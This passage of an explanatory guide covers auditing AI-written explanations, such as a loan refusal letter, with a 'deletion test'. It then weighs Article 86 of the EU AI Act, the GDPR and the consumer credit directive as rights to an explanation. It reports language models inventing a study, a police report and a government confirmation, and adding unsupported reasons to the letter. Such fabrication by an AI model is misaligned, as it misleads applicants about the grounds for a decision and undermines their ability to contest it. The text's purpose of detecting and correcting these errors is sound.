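| C | Deletes the study and the default rate, then checks for other citations | None |
| D | Deletes the pattern and the verdict, because the file has no fact that could save either | None |
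| E | Deletes it, because no evidence favours it | None |
| F | Deletes the claim about low savings and reports the gap | "We have no figure for your savings." |

If the lender has already sent the original letter, it should send the applicant a correction, because quietly changing the saved copy won't help them. The correction should name each false reason, so that someone who has started an appeal about late payments knows they can stop. Restarting any deadline for appealing would also be fair.

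### The deletion test

Repairing claims one at a time can produce a letter in which every sentence is accurate but the conclusion no longer has a basis. The *deletion test* checks for this:

1. Write down the explanation's conclusion in one sentence.
2. Delete every unsupported claim.
3. Delete any remaining claim that depended on one of them.
4. Read what is left and ask whether the conclusion still follows.

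The third step matters for sentence D. Removing "people who choose long terms manage money badly" leaves "you are a poor risk" without the only reason the explanation gave for it.

Only sentence A survives in the loan explanation. Whether that is enough depends on the conclusion:

| Conclusion | Does it follow from sentence A? |
|---|---|
| The length of the loan was the largest factor against you | Yes |
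| You would have got the loan with a shorter term | No, because the sentence doesn't show how close the score was to the cut-off, or how a shorter term would change it |
| You are a poor risk | No, because the sentence describes how the system treated one feature of the loan |

The original letter reads as an argument for the third conclusion, and that argument fails. The refusal may still have been correct, because the lender's system might have had good grounds for it that the language model never received. The test can't reveal those grounds, but it does show that the lender must either find evidence for "you are a poor risk" or stop claiming it.

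The claim that smoking raises the risk of heart disease is still supported without the invented study, because real research backs it. But in the butcher case, the model concluded that the killings had really happened, and nothing supports that conclusion without the invented police report and government confirmation.

Passing the test doesn't make it safe to leave the unsupported claims in. If a letter contained both sentence A and sentence B, A would still be true, but the applicant would waste an appeal on late payments. The test also can't detect a missing reason, such as the loan size left out of Pratama and Tseng's example, so a checker still has to compare the letter with the attribution table.

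If the lender asks a model to fill the gaps left by the deletions, it should check the result. The shortened letter is less satisfying to read, and a model that tries to make it more persuasive may add new claims of the same kinds as those deleted.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, an unsupported explanation can also be a legal problem. Article 86 of the AI Act, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The *deployer*, the organisation that used the system to make the decision, has to provide them.

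The right applies only if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as employment, education and essential services. (Systems for critical infrastructure are on the list but exempt from this article.) The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. In the loan case, then, the scoring system would bring the refusal under Article 86, and the lender would have to explain the decision even though a language model wrote the letter.

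#### Does it apply yet?

As of December 2026, this is unclear. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave the starting date as 2 August 2026. The EU then amended the AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on that date, but the amendment postponed the main rules for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027.

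The amendment's final text (Council of the EU, 2026) postpones the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so one could argue that it has applied since August. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so one could equally argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until those rules start.

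Another part of the amendment makes the later date more plausible. For high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start, the Act will generally apply only if their design changes significantly after that. (Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.) If Article 86 already applied, it would cover a private lender's scoring system now and then stop covering it in December 2027, which would be odd. Under this wording, a lender that kept an old system unchanged might stay outside Article 86 even after that date.

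#### Other rights to an explanation

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and loan applicants may have two other routes. One is the right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) concerned an Austrian phone company that had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, notes in its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR right does.

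The second route is the EU's new consumer credit directive. Its text (reproduced by Lawplayer) requires member states to give consumers a right to "a clear and comprehensible explanation" when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. Consumers can also ask for a person to intervene. According to Huertas (2024) in *Consumer Credit Directive 2.0*, the directive applies in full from 20 November 2026. The details depend on national law, but the directive may matter more than Article 86 for a loan refused today.

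Article 86 could still fill gaps in the GDPR, whose protection against automated decisions covers only those made solely by automated means. Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. Adding a loan officer wouldn't necessarily exempt the system from the high-risk rules either. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk.

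#### How an unsupported claim could defeat the right

Article 86 does not explicitly require explanations to be accurate. But if a lender cites late payments as a reason when payment history had counted in the applicant's favour, it has misreported one of the decision's main elements. Even if that explanation is clearly written, it would be hard to call it meaningful.

BEUC argues that an explanation must let people detect errors and decide whether to complain. Each kind of unsupported claim can prevent this. Sentence B directs the applicant to the wrong part of the file, and sentence C may discourage them from looking at all. Sentence D gives them a judgement about a type of borrower instead of a reason they can contest. Sentence E may lead them to deny a plan that never affected the score. BEUC is a consumer lobby, and regulators may settle on a less demanding standard, but the Court used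 similar reasoning about credit assessments under the GDPR.

An accurate attribution isn't a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest or correct the decision, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on earlier work by the legal scholars Edwards and Veale. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) similarly finds the technical methods for explaining credit scores inadequate and argues for a broad reading of "explanation" in Article 86. A lender that sends only the attribution table may therefore not have explained its decision adequately, even if every entry is right.

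Enforcement is also uncertain. The amended Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises such systems. But Article 86 isn't on the Act's list of breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, though member states can set other penalties.

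The repaired loan letter would still not meet Article 86. It names the main factor for and against the applicant and states that the savings figure is missing, but leaves out the role of the scoring system. The lender would have to add that an automated system scored the application, whether that score alone decided the refusal, and whether an employee reviewed it. Those facts should come from the lender's records, because anything a language model wrote about them from the applicant's file alone would be a guess.
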